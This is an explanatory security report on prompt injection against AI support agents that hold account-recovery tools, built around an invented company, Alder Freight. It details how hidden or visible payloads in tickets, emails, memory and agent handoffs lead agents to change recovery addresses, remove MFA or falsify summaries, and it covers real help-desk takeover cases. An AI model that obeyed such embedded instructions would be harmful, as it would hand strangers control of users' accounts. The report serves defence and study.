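# Prompt injection through hidden instructions in tickets, emails and web pages, and the risk to account recovery

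## Agents, prompt injection and account recovery: the background

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will read, worded so that the model follows them against the wishes of the people who run or use the software. If the model can only write, the harm is limited to bad text. But developers also connect models to tools that look up records, send messages and change settings. A model connected to such tools is an agent, and one that handles requests from customers or employees is a support agent.

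Some people write to a help desk because they cannot log in. Account recovery restores their access, and it necessarily lets someone past the ordinary login. A support agent with recovery tools can therefore give an account to the wrong person. A stranger who gains influence over those tools can take over an account without the victim's password.

### How an agent works

Alder Freight is an invented company. Its employees send tickets, which are written requests for help, to the help desk through a web form or by email. A support agent works through the queue and has five tools.

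| Tool | What the model supplies | What the software then does |
|---|---|---|
| Read a ticket | A ticket number | Returns the text of the ticket, with any emails attached to it |
| Find an account | A name or email address | Returns the matching employee's account details |
| Send a reset link | An account | Sends a link for setting a new password to the recovery address on file |
| Change the recovery address | An account and a new address | Replaces the email address or phone number to which reset links and codes go |
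| Remove MFA | An account | Turns off multi-factor authentication (MFA), the second proof that login needs besides the password |

The tools work on any employee's account. The software behind them checks that the account exists and nothing more.

That software runs a loop around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Alder's has the same outline. The software assembles a prompt from the operator's instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's message. It sends the prompt to the model, which produces either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request to use one of the tools. If the model produces a tool call, the software executes it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message without a tool call.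 The "context" is all the text the model receives on a given pass, whatever its source.

Suppose Alder's managers have instructed the agent to resolve lockouts, and a help-desk worker asks it to deal with the next ticket. The model makes a call to read the ticket, which is from Priya, who has forgotten her password. Her words are added to the context. The model then makes one call to find her account and another to send her a reset link, and writes a short note saying the job is done. When it writes that note, its context is a single sequence containing text by Alder's managers, the help-desk worker and Priya, along with records from the company's directory.

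Items in the sequence carry role labels, and Bolin lists four in descending order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant. The role indicates how much weight the content should have, but current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In Codex, each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a file that the agent reads at the first step is still in the prompt at the tenth, unless the history has grown so long that the software has condensed it.

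A tool call is only a request. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model outputs the name of a tool and a set of arguments, and for most tools the developer's own code takes these, runs the operation and sends back the result. So Alder's software receives something equivalent to "send reset link, account 2071". The name and the number do not show whose words led to them. The software can refuse the request, so this is the natural place for deterministic checks, but Alder has hardly any. Such checks are rules that ordinary code enforces, and their results do not depend on the model's output.

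### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was told to translate a text into French, but the text contained an instruction to output something else. GPT-3 followed that instruction, even after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain such tricks. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and argued that this was a security problem, because companies were already building products on prompts of this kind.

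Willison had in mind SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A careless program builds a database command by adding a visitor's input to its own text, so a visitor who types part of a command instead of a username can get the database to run it. The translation service was built the same way, with the developer's instruction and the stranger's text in a single string. The remedy for databases is the parameterised query, which sends the data separately so that the database never interprets it as a command. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but in April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture. David C thinks the comparison itself does harm, because developers who remember the remedy for SQL injection may expect one for prompt injection, and he sees a good chance that there will never be one.

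In direct injection, the attacker types the payload, the instruction he wants the model to follow, into the conversation. Within days of Willison's post, Twitter users did this to a recruitment company's bot that replied to any mention of remote work. They got it to disclose its instructions and to say that it would overthrow the president. The bot could only post text, so the attack could do little more than embarrass the company.

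*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) dropped the assumption that the attacker is the model's user. In what the paper named indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the model will read while doing a task for someone else. In David C's example, a candidate hides an instruction in his CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it. The paper listed many other routes, including public web pages found through search, page text invisible to human visitors, emails an assistant processes automatically, passages the user copies and pastes without reading, and images. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion software and their own test applications built on GPT-4. Because they tested 2023 products, their results don't establish how often such attacks work today. The paper matters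 as history because it described an attacker who never uses the victim's software directly and whose text the victim may never see.

At Alder, the same payload can be a direct or an indirect injection, depending on how it reaches the support agent. The injection is direct if a stranger types the payload into a chat with the agent, and indirect if he puts it in a ticket that the agent reads because a help-desk worker asked it to clear the queue. He may also get the payload into somebody else's ticket, for example through an email that Priya forwards with her question.

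People write tickets to ask for things, so an agent that ignored every request in them would be useless. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by describing indirect injection as allowing instructions in outside content to influence an agent beyond the authority granted to that content. Priya's ticket has the authority to start a reset of her own password, but not to rewrite Alder's rules or access a colleague's account.

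A wrongful reset can also happen without injection. Suppose a stranger writes that he is Priya and asks for her reset links to go to a new address, and the agent makes the change. No text has overridden Alder's instructions. The agent did the job Alder built it for, but on behalf of someone with no right to ask. Alder needed to check who was asking, because better resistance to hidden instructions would not have prevented the change. Anyone reading about a real incident, including the Instagram account takeovers of 2026, has to work out which of these failures occurred before deciding what would have prevented it.

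Jailbreaking is often confused with prompt injection. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into the model itself, and prompt injection as an attack on an application through untrusted text joined to the developer's trusted prompt. He holds that without this joining, an attack is not prompt injection. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, instead counts jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. Its earlier *LLM01* treated jailbreaking as a synonym for direct prompt injection.

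Willison's distinction is the more useful one for account recovery. A jailbreaker wants output that the model's maker has trained it to withhold, but sending a reset link is a task Alder wants its agent to do many times a day. Training a model to refuse dangerous topics does not teach it to refuse this task.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers had a name for this kind of problem, the "confused deputy", long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory. The compiler had permission to write in that directory because it stored usage statistics there, and the billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and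 one user who had learned the name of the billing file entered it. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy could not blame the problem on any line of code. The code for the debugging output was correct when its author wrote it, and became wrong only when the engineers added the permission. In his view, the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that had installed it, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the person making a request and ends up using that authority for them.

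Checking for the billing file's name would have protected only one of several sensitive files. The engineers added a way for the compiler to choose explicitly between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for his own output file. He would have none for the billing file, so he could not direct the compiler to write to it.

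Alder's support agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. Priya has authority over her own account at most, but the agent's tools work on every account, and a call to change a recovery address does not record whose authority it rests on. The parallel applies to the polite impostor as well as to the injected instruction. If anything, the impostor is closer to Hardy's user, who gave a file name where the compiler expected one and hid no commands in it.

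David C prefers this comparison to the one with SQL injection, but he argues that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". He would have designers assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to every tool the agent can call. He offers no measurements to support this planning assumption, but it is a sensible way to assess a list of tools. For Alder's managers, it means assuming that a successful injection would let a stranger use all five tools directly.

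### How account recovery works

A password is a secret that the user chooses. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) adds another proof of identity, often a one-time code. The service sends this short-lived number to the user's phone or email to check that the user controls it. MFA with exactly two proofs is usually called 2FA.

This works until someone loses the phone or forgets the password. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Digital Identity Guidelines*, by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, in July 2025. The guidelines reserve the term "account recovery" for users who have lost control of what they need to log in at the required level of security. NIST treats a user who has forgotten a password but can still log in by another method as only adding a new means of login. Most people would call both cases a password reset, and a help desk gets both in the same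 queue.

NIST recognises four general ways to recover an account:

- The user presents a recovery code that the service issued earlier, for the user to print or write down and keep offline.
- The service sends a fresh code to a recovery address.
- The service sends a code to a trusted associate whom the user named in advance.
- The user repeats part of the identity check that the service made when the account was new.

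A reset link is a web link with a code inside it, so it belongs in the same category as the codes that users type in themselves. It works for whoever opens it, so someone who controls the recovery address may also be able to control the password.

NIST also lets a service add its own recovery method, and gives the example of interaction with an agent, meaning a representative of the service. The service must base such a method on a risk analysis and document it. A help desk that restores access is one such method, whether a person or a language model answers the tickets.

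A service could decline to offer account recovery. IDPro, a professional association for people who manage digital identity, gives the example of Reddit, where a user who has lost the password, the MFA devices and the backup codes cannot get the account back. IDPro says this may be the right choice, depending on the threats a service faces. Alder can hardly do the same, because its employees cannot work without their accounts. A person or a piece of software at Alder therefore has to judge whether the writer of a ticket owns the account, without the usual proofs.

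If Priya has only forgotten her password, a reset link sent to the address on file is enough. If she has also lost access to that address, someone must change it before she can use a link. If she has lost the phone she used as her second proof, someone must also remove MFA before she can log in with a new password. Alder gave its agent its two most dangerous tools, changing the address and removing MFA, to help employees in this position, but Priya's ticket reads much like an impostor's.

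## How text in a ticket, email or web page becomes a tool call

A stranger wants to take over Priya's account at Alder Freight. He opens the help desk's web form, which requires no login because locked-out employees need to use it, and reports that a delivery-tracking page won't load. In the same ticket he includes a payload, an instruction to replace the recovery address on Priya's account with his own. He has no password and cannot see Alder's software. Several more steps must succeed before his instruction can change her account.

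### Delivery

The attacker needs to put text where the agent will later read it. At Alder this is easy, because the form exists to receive text from people the company has not yet identified. An email to the help desk would also work, as would a web page if the agent searched the web for a fix to the tracking problem.

Wang and colleagues give a compact notation for the situation. The user's task is $G_u$, the agent is $\pi$, the external content it consults is $X_e$, and the part of that content under the attacker's control is $M_a$:

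$$G_u \longrightarrow \pi \longrightarrow X_e \supset M_a \longrightarrow \text{altered agent behaviour}$$

At Alder, $G_u$ is the help-desk worker's request to handle the next ticket, and $X_e$ is everything the agent reads while handling it, including the company's own directory records. $M_a$ is the stranger's ticket. If he had instead got his text into an email that Priya forwarded, $M_a$ would be only that email, and the rest of her ticket would be genuine.

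On this account, the security failure occurs when $M_a$ influences the agent "as though it carried instruction authority". This definition depends on the kind of influence the text has, which Alder's software cannot measure.

### Concealment

The attacker may also want to hide the payload from people. On 7 October 2026, Barracuda, an email security company, published an analysis of phishing emails that contained both a conventional lure for the recipient and hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. Infosecurity Magazine reports four hiding methods that Barracuda often found.

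| Method | How it works | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | The text sits in a part of the message's code that mail programs and browsers do not display | Nothing |
| Invisible styling | Formatting rules make the text invisible, for example by giving it no size or the colour of the background | Nothing, or a blank space |
| Zero-width characters | Characters that take up no room on the screen sit among the visible ones | Ordinary text |
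| Base64 encoding | A standard scheme rewrites the text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols | A meaningless string |

HTML comments and invisible styling work because the program that displays a message can leave out text that other software passes to the model. The security company Forcepoint tested this on an email summariser, using white text with a font size of zero. According to ReversingLabs, the model received 1,009 characters, of which the user saw 537. If Alder's software passed on only the text that a person would see, a payload hidden in either way would never reach the model. A Base64 string would still reach it, because the string is visible and only its meaning is hidden. For that attack to work, the model must decode the string and then act on the result.

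Another method hides instructions in invisible copies of the ordinary letters and digits, which are part of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Microsoft (2026) built a search for these characters to find hidden prompts in email. An early version caught the emojis for the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, which legitimately contain them. After Microsoft tuned the search, its hits rose sharply on 9 February 2026, but ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* explains that the messages Microsoft sampled held no instructions to an AI assistant. The senders had put invisible characters inside financial words so that spam filters would not match those words, and this pattern made up about 96% of the flagged volume.

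Counting invisible characters therefore doesn't measure how common prompt injection is. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign it reported was, but hidden instructions do appear in real mail. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a false Booking.com invoice of 6 September 2025 with a hidden block telling any language model that read it to classify the email as benign. The block targeted a security scanner and didn't need any tools to work.

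### Visible text

Hiding the instructions helps the attacker only if somebody looks at the message before the agent acts. At Alder the agent works through the queue by itself and nobody looks at the messages first, so the attacker could write them in plain view.

Even a person who read the message might not object to it. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) constructed 4,200 pairs of ordinary business emails, with the two emails in each pair identical except for one clause. In one version the clause claimed that the recipient's assistant already had authority to act, and in the other it made a neutral request. Neither version used wording commonly associated with prompt injection, such as a demand to disregard earlier instructions. Two detection programs made by Meta could hardly tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where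 guessing would score 0.5.

The test was hard and perhaps unfair, since the programs were given only the email, and nothing in an email shows whether its claim of authority is true. But a filter on Alder's ticket queue would have the same limitation.

In the same experiment, an agent built on Meta's Llama 3.3 replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones, even though the user had asked only for a summary. The false claim of authority added about four percentage points. In most cases the agent would have replied simply because the email invited it to, so an attacker has little reason to hide the instructions.

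### Retrieval into the context

The payload has no effect until the agent reads it. For the ticket, that happens when the help-desk worker asks the agent to deal with the next item. The model calls the tool for reading tickets, and the software adds the result, including the stranger's text, to the context. The 2026 paper *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* likewise describes the injected instruction as being in the context alongside the operator's prompt and the user's task.

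With email, more time can pass before the assistant reads the hidden instruction. In *Phishing attacks shift from people to AI* (Mashabane, 2026), Lionel Dartnall of the security company Check Point describes how an attacker can "park" an instruction in a harmless-looking message. The message stays in the inbox until the assistant searches old mail for an unrelated task. The attack can work even if the victim never opens the message and the attacker doesn't know when the search will happen.

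For the attack to get past this stage, the agent must open the item that contains the payload, and the software must pass the part containing it to the model. A tool that returned only a ticket's number and category would stop the attack here, but the agent could then do little for Priya. Once the payload is in the model's context, it normally stays there, so the model must ignore it every time it chooses the next step.

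### Interpretation as an instruction

For the attack to work, the model must then treat the payload as an instruction. Attackers word their payloads to encourage this, and the same few framings recur.

One tactic is to claim authority. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), a benchmark for customer-service agents, includes messages in which people pose as a trust-and-safety team or the chair of a landlords' association and ask for things an ordinary customer could not have. Most of the benchmark's messages are direct injections, but an attacker can make the same kind of claim in a ticket. Alder's attacker, for example, might claim to be the head of IT.

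The attacker might instead format part of the ticket to look like a system message from Alder's managers or from the software itself. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian distinguish this from claimed authority by which fact the attacker falsifies. He lies about who sent the text when he imitates a system message, and about what was authorised when he claims prior approval, though in the second case he may be open about who he is.

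An attacker can also write the payload to look like a step of the legitimate task. Wang and colleagues wrote some of their test payloads as plain commands and others as workflow guidance, in the style of a note assigning work. At Alder, an attacker would describe the change of address as part of the normal procedure for closing such a ticket. This approach involves no impersonation of a powerful person that someone could catch, and real tickets do contain notes on procedure.

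Hidden instructions can work because models do not reliably track where text came from. Labels marking the user's words and tool output are supposed to let them do this, but the labels only surround a passage. The tokens inside it (words and pieces of words) are the same whoever wrote them. The word "change" is the same token in a manager's instruction and in the stranger's ticket, so the model has to work out each passage's authority from its surroundings.

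*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models internally treat text resembling a user's message as a user's message, even when it is labelled as tool output. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from a model's internal activity. Because only the labels differed, the classifier could learn only their effect. The researchers then labelled real user messages as tool output, which is how a payload arrives in an agent. Across four models, the classifier still gave the text a 76 to 88% probability of being a user's words, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output.

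They also linked this confusion to behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, they kept the command fixed and varied the text around it. The attack worked 2% of the time when the model's internal activity least resembled its response to a user, and 70% of the time when the resemblance was strongest. The four models in the classifier experiments had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the largest systems. Within that range, it is good evidence for the mechanism because the classifier took its reading before the model wrote anything.

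Training is the other half of the explanation. Developers train models to do what users ask and to treat tool output as information for the job. A model that did not readily follow instructions would be no use as an agent. When the model mistakes the stranger's sentence for the help-desk worker's, it follows that sentence as it was trained to follow a user's request.

Even with better labels, an agent would still need to verify what the text claims. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. An agent can recognise that the statement came from outside and still not know whether the approval is real. They argue informally from cases like this that no fixed policy can block every false claim without also blocking some true ones. The argument assumes that the agent can't check the claim. Alder could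 look for the approval in a record that the sender can't edit, so the paper's title is stronger than its argument supports.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

When the agent looks up an employee in Alder's directory, by contrast, ordinary code sends the database a parameterised query, which is a fixed command with a gap for the name. If the stranger supplies a piece of a database command instead of a name, the database searches for an employee with that text as their name and finds nobody. The command was complete before his text arrived, so nothing he puts in the gap can become part of it.

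David C argues that parameterised queries work because they enforce a separation that databases already have: the engine executes instructions, and it stores data or uses it in a query. A language model has only one operation, predicting the next token from the text so far, and nothing in its prompt enforces a separation between instructions and data. He sees training a model to prioritise instructions, marking passages as data and scanning for injections as attempts to overlay the distinction on a technology that lacks it.

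Ye and colleagues' classifier could read the role labels from the models' internal activity, so models do learn something of the distinction. But they learn it as one signal among several, and the attacker controls the others. David C's conclusion therefore still applies when deciding what Alder's agent may do. A role label makes prompt injection less likely to succeed, but it doesn't guarantee protection the way a parameterised query does against SQL injection.

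He also warns that prompt injection may cause a wave of breaches like the one from SQL injection if companies don't design for it, since they are now building language models into most kinds of software. By his account, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites and few sites had dealt with the risk. Better defaults made the attack rare only after a decade of breaches.

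The comparison has another weakness that matters particularly for account recovery. A parameterised query prevents a value from becoming a command, but it does not check that the value is right. If the stranger's email address is supplied in place of Priya's, the query will store it. Even a perfect equivalent for language models would not prevent that attack.

### Choice of tool and parameters

The model now has to turn the payload into a call that Alder's software will accept. The attacker doesn't need to know what the tools are called. Their descriptions are already in the model's context, so he can say what he wants in ordinary language and leave the model to match it to a tool. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) makes the usual assumption that the attacker sees neither the operator's prompt nor the tool definitions and controls only the content that a tool returns. Alder's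 attacker does have to identify Priya, but her name is enough, because the agent has a tool for finding accounts.

Liang, Hu and colleagues, in *SIEVE*, a paper on a defence for agents, write a proposed action as

$$a_t = (\tau_t, \theta_t)$$

where $\tau_t$ is the tool and $\theta_t$ the set of arguments the model supplies at step $t$. The notation is useful here because an injection can alter either part, or neither.

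In the stranger's ticket about the tracking page, the payload adds a tool call that changes an employee's recovery address, which is not needed to fix a web page. Someone who read the log would see that the call does not belong, and a rule could in principle stop tickets in the category "website fault" from triggering account changes.

Suppose Priya really has lost access to her old address and asks for a change. She forwards an email thread to explain the problem, and it includes a message from the attacker that presents a different address as the correct one. The agent calls the expected tool, for the right employee, on the day she asked for it, and only the address argument is wrong. Liang and colleagues describe the same pattern with a bill. The user asks an agent to pay it, and the document with the genuine account number also contains an instruction to send an extra fee to the attacker.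 Both payments use the same authorised tool and take their details from the same document, so checking which tools the agent may use, or which document a value came from, does not distinguish the genuine payment from the fraudulent one.

That makes a changed parameter the more dangerous of the two for a help desk. The log looks normal, so Alder could catch the substitution only by comparing the new address with something outside the ticket.

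The attack can also work without a tool call by the agent. Alder could take away the tools for changing addresses and removing MFA, and have the agent write a summary for a help-desk worker who makes the changes by hand. An attacker could then use the payload to falsify the summary. The worker would read that the employee has passed an identity check and needs a new address, and would enter the attacker's address. Barracuda found this approach in an invoice email, where a hidden block instructed the recipient's AI to add a false priority action changing a supplier's payment details. In Forcepoint's test, the hidden text instructed the summariser to ignore the legitimate message and not to mention that message or the instruction.

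People may trust such a summary more than the email itself. eSecurity Planet's *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* points out that the attacker's message arrives in the assistant's voice and appears system-generated. The worker at Alder has learned to be wary of strangers' emails, but the summary comes from his own company's software. The attack continues only if he acts without opening the original ticket, and the agent is meant to save him from having to open it.

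### Execution

For the tracking-page ticket, Alder's software receives a request to change the recovery address on Priya's account, with the new address filled in. It confirms that the account exists and makes the change.

The attack can still fail here if the model picked the wrong employee or left out an argument, because the software then returns an error. The error goes into the context like any other result, and the model may correct its request and try again. An attacker may also send several tickets before one works. David C expects attackers to need this kind of practice, so he recommends that organisations log failed tool calls and respond to them as possible early signs of an attack.

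### The report to a person

The help-desk worker has seen none of this. Lee and colleagues point out that users of this type of agent see only its final reply, not its tool calls or their results. If the agent's note says only that it has looked into the tracking page, he has no reason to suspect anything. They call this a covert success. If the note also mentions a new address for Priya, the success is overt, and he can ask why.

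The usual measure of success counts both outcomes the same way because the tool call happened in both. But the difference could determine whether Priya keeps the account. A worker who notices within a minute may be able to restore the old address before the attacker uses the new one. The note arrives after the change, so it can only help Alder repair the damage. Having the software report changes itself would be safer, since the model writes the note with the payload still in its context.

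### Stored memory and other agents

So far the payload has lasted only as long as the job. Suppose that Alder gives its agent a memory, a store of notes that it writes for itself and consults in later sessions. The stranger's payload now leads the agent to note that Priya has a new recovery address, rather than to change the address. Weeks later she is locked out, and the agent retrieves the note while handling her genuine request and uses the wrong address for her reset. By then the original ticket is long closed, and the stranger's claim looks like one of Alder's own records because the note doesn't include the source of the information.

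Researchers have built attacks of this sort, and Wang and colleagues describe two of them. AgentPoison plants records in an agent's memory so that a trigger chosen by the attacker retrieves them. In MINJA, the attacker has no access to the memory and gets records into it just by sending the agent queries. In both, the effect can appear long after the attacker has planted the records. Besides the usual conditions, the agent must save the false record and a later search must select it.

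The size of this risk in practice is hard to estimate. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers by the part of the agent under attack and by how long the attack takes to work. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that build up across sessions. Chu sorted the papers alone, and a second reader might change the exact counts, but an agent's score on an ordinary injection test is little evidence of whether an attack through its memory could succeed a month later.

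A payload can also pass from one agent to another. Many companies would split Alder's work between an agent that reads and sorts tickets and a second that holds the recovery tools. The first agent reads strangers' text but can't change any accounts. However, it writes a summary for the second agent. If the payload makes the first agent write that Priya has confirmed her identity and needs a new address, the second agent acts on that summary without seeing the ticket. Liang and colleagues test their defence against a category of attack called handoff injection, and Chu warns that one compromised agent can spread an attacker's aims to others because agents trust each other.

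Something similar can happen without a second language model. In an earlier analysis in IDM's *Threat Spotlight*, Barracuda warns that attackers could abuse AI features in email security products to escalate help-desk tickets without verification. The ticket would then reach the next stage with a higher status than its author could have given it. The attack continues if the agent, program or help-desk worker receiving the ticket takes that status as proof that somebody has already checked it.

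## What an attacker gains at each step of account recovery

A single wrongful call by Alder's support agent rarely gives a stranger full access to Priya's account. The table shows what a stranger who starts with only her name gains from one call.

| Tool | What he gains | What he still lacks | Does Priya notice? | How Alder can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a ticket | Nothing directly, because the text goes to the model | A way to get the text out of Alder | No | It can't, once the text has left the company |
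| Find an account | Nothing directly, for the same reason | A way to get her details out of Alder | No | It can't, once the details have left the company |
| Send a reset link | Nothing, because the link goes to the address on file | Access to that address | Probably, because she receives a link she didn't request | Cancel the link |
| Change the recovery address | Every later reset link and code | A link to open, and her second proof | Only if Alder writes to the old address | Restore the old address and cancel any links sent to the new one |
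| Remove MFA | An account that only a password protects | The password | Perhaps, if she wonders why the login has become shorter | Turn MFA back on and register her device again |

The first two tools are fairly harmless at Alder because the agent's closing note goes to a help-desk worker. If the agent also replied to whoever wrote the ticket, a payload could make it include Priya's account details.

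Changing the recovery address could do more damage than the table shows. The table covers the case where Priya's second proof, such as an app on her phone, is separate from that address. Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023), in *We've Disabled MFA for You*, read the help pages of 1,303 websites with MFA and found that 559 offered codes by text message. If Alder sent login codes to the same phone number as its reset links, one wrongful change to that number would redirect both.

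The last column covers only the setting that the agent changed. *A Transcontinental Analysis of Account Remediation Protocols of Popular Websites* (2023) cites earlier work on 57 US websites that divided the repair of a compromised account into five phases: discovering the compromise, recovering the account, limiting access, restoring the service and preventing a repeat. Reversing a tool call is only part of that work. If the stranger has already logged in, his session may stay open after Alder changes the password, and Alder cannot take back any files the stranger copied.

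### Combinations of calls

The number of calls the stranger needs depends on what he has before he writes the ticket.

| What he already has | Calls needed without MFA | Calls needed with MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Only Priya's name | Change the recovery address, then send a reset link | The same two calls, and remove MFA |
| Access to the mailbox on file | Send a reset link | Send a reset link and remove MFA |
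| Her current password | None | Remove MFA |

With only a reset link, a stranger can't log in to an account with MFA. He can set a new password, but the login page also requires the second proof, which is on Priya's phone. Her old password no longer works, though, so she must write to the help desk herself. If the agent also removes MFA, the stranger can log in with the new password.

Alder's software would accept all three calls in the first row because it checks each one separately. The combination wouldn't look odd to a person either, because an employee who has lost her phone, password and old mailbox needs the same three calls.

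A changed recovery address also gives the stranger a way to return. Suppose Alder discovers the takeover, gives Priya a new password and turns MFA back on, but overlooks the address. The next reset link for her account will go to the stranger. He will need to get MFA wrongly removed again before he can log in, but he won't need to get the address changed again.

Every entry in the last column includes the removal of MFA, an obvious target. An attacker can buy a leaked password or guess a weak one, but MFA still requires a second proof of identity. The attacker could steal that too. A joint advisory on the criminal group Scattered Spider (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025) describes how its members persuaded mobile carriers to move a victim's phone number to a SIM card they held. If a help desk removes MFA on request, the attacker doesn't need the phone or the number.

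### The weakest route into an account

Priya may log in with a long password and a hardware key, a small device that proves her identity, and still be no safer than the help desk's recovery process. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) shows why by treating an account as a graph of the routes into it. If a route needs two things together, the paper gives the pair the higher of their two security scores, because an attacker must obtain both. If either of two routes is enough, the lower score counts, because he can choose the easier one:

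$$s(A \text{ and } B) = \max\big(s(A), s(B)\big), \qquad s(A \text{ or } B) = \min\big(s(A), s(B)\big)$$

Recovery is an "or", since it exists for people who can't use the ordinary login. Suppose the password scores low, the hardware key scores high, and a help desk that believes whatever a ticket says scores low. The account as a whole then scores

$$\min\big(\max(\text{low}, \text{high}), \text{low}\big) = \text{low}$$

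A better key would not change the result. Alder would have to make the recovery route harder or close it.

The scoring is rough. Two medium obstacles get the same score as one. The researchers also scored every recovery mailbox as low because they could not assess each email account, although some people protect their mail very well. But the argument about the weakest route depends only on the attacker being able to choose among the recovery routes.

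In August and September 2022, Amft and colleagues tested account recovery on 71 websites. They created accounts, turned on MFA, waited a week and then tried to get in without their second factor or backup codes. If a site had no automatic recovery procedure, they wrote to its support team saying they had lost a backpack containing their phone and wallet. They regained 37 accounts. Access to the mailbox was enough for 26 of these, and four sites let them in at once without asking for anything. Two sites designed for teams asked the account's owner to approve the request, but the researchers were the only user, so they received the request in their own mailbox and approved it.

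These were new accounts with almost nothing in them, and some sites said that was why they saw no harm in restoring access. A payroll account might get more scrutiny. For six of the accounts, the main second factor was email, which the researchers still had. Even so, about 20 sites that used a different second factor waived it for someone who could read the account's email.

The help pages show the same gap between login and recovery. Of the 1,303 sites, 179 accepted hardware keys or similar tokens for login, but none offered them for recovery. The most common documented procedure, at 491 sites, was to contact support.

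### From one account to others

If the stranger gets into Priya's mailbox, he can receive reset links from every service that uses it as a recovery address, and he can tell from her old messages which services those are. Anyone who can read the mailbox can also read the one-time codes sent there, and so can an AI assistant with the same access that is under an attacker's influence.

*SMS Goes Nuclear* (2021) distinguishes two types of connection between accounts. Some accounts are linked directly, while others contain personal data, such as a phone number, address or citizen ID number, that another service accepts as proof of identity. An attacker may find everything he is missing in one account or need to combine data from two or more. Amft and colleagues found that some services require little proof. Support teams asked them for facts such as the date the account was created, which they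 could look up in their inbox.

An administrator's account is even more valuable, because an administrator can change other people's accounts. Okta sells software that companies use to manage employees' logins, and its highest customer role is Super Administrator. Okta's advisory *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (2023) reports that several US customers had recently described callers who phoned their IT service desks and tried to persuade staff to reset every MFA factor on a Super Administrator's account. The callers appeared either to have the password already or to be able to manipulate the system that checked it, so they seemed to need only the reset from the service desk.

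Okta describes what the attackers did with the administrator accounts they took over:

1. They logged in from a device and network address that the account had never used before, through a proxy that hid their location.
2. They gave other accounts higher privileges or reset the MFA of other administrators. In some cases, they removed the requirement for a second proof from the login rules.
3. They set up a second identity provider, a service that tells applications who a user is, and kept control of it. Okta's software lets a company accept logins from another company's identity provider, which is useful after a merger.
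4. In their own provider, they changed a username to match that of a real employee. The victim company's applications then admitted them as that employee.

By the last step, the attackers no longer needed the employee's password or second factor. Restoring the first administrator's MFA would not remove the second identity provider, so the "undo" in the table of tools would come too late.

Okta had an interest in showing that the failure lay at its customers' service desks, and it does not name the customers. But it published the attackers' network addresses for 29 July to 19 August 2023 and the log events defenders can search for, so customers could check Okta's description of the attacks against their own records.

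Alder's tools work on administrators' accounts as well as Priya's. If a stranger has an administrator's password, one wrongful call to remove that account's MFA could put the whole company at risk.

### The Clorox calls

The most detailed public account of such calls comes from a lawsuit, and much of it remains allegation. It is undisputed that Clorox, a US maker of cleaning products, suffered a cyberattack in August 2023. The company took systems offline, told federal regulators that the attack had disrupted its business, and went back to processing orders by hand. Infosecurity Magazine's *Clorox Sues IT Service Provider Cognizant for Causing 2023 Cyber-Attack* puts the expenses at $49 million or more.

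On 22 July 2025, Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that had run its help desk, for $380 million in damages. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* quotes the complaint. According to Clorox, a caller on 11 August 2023 asked for a new password for an employee's Okta account. The help-desk worker told him to connect to the company's private network first. He said he had no password for that either, and the worker reset both. The caller then said his Microsoft MFA wasn't working, and the worker reset that too.

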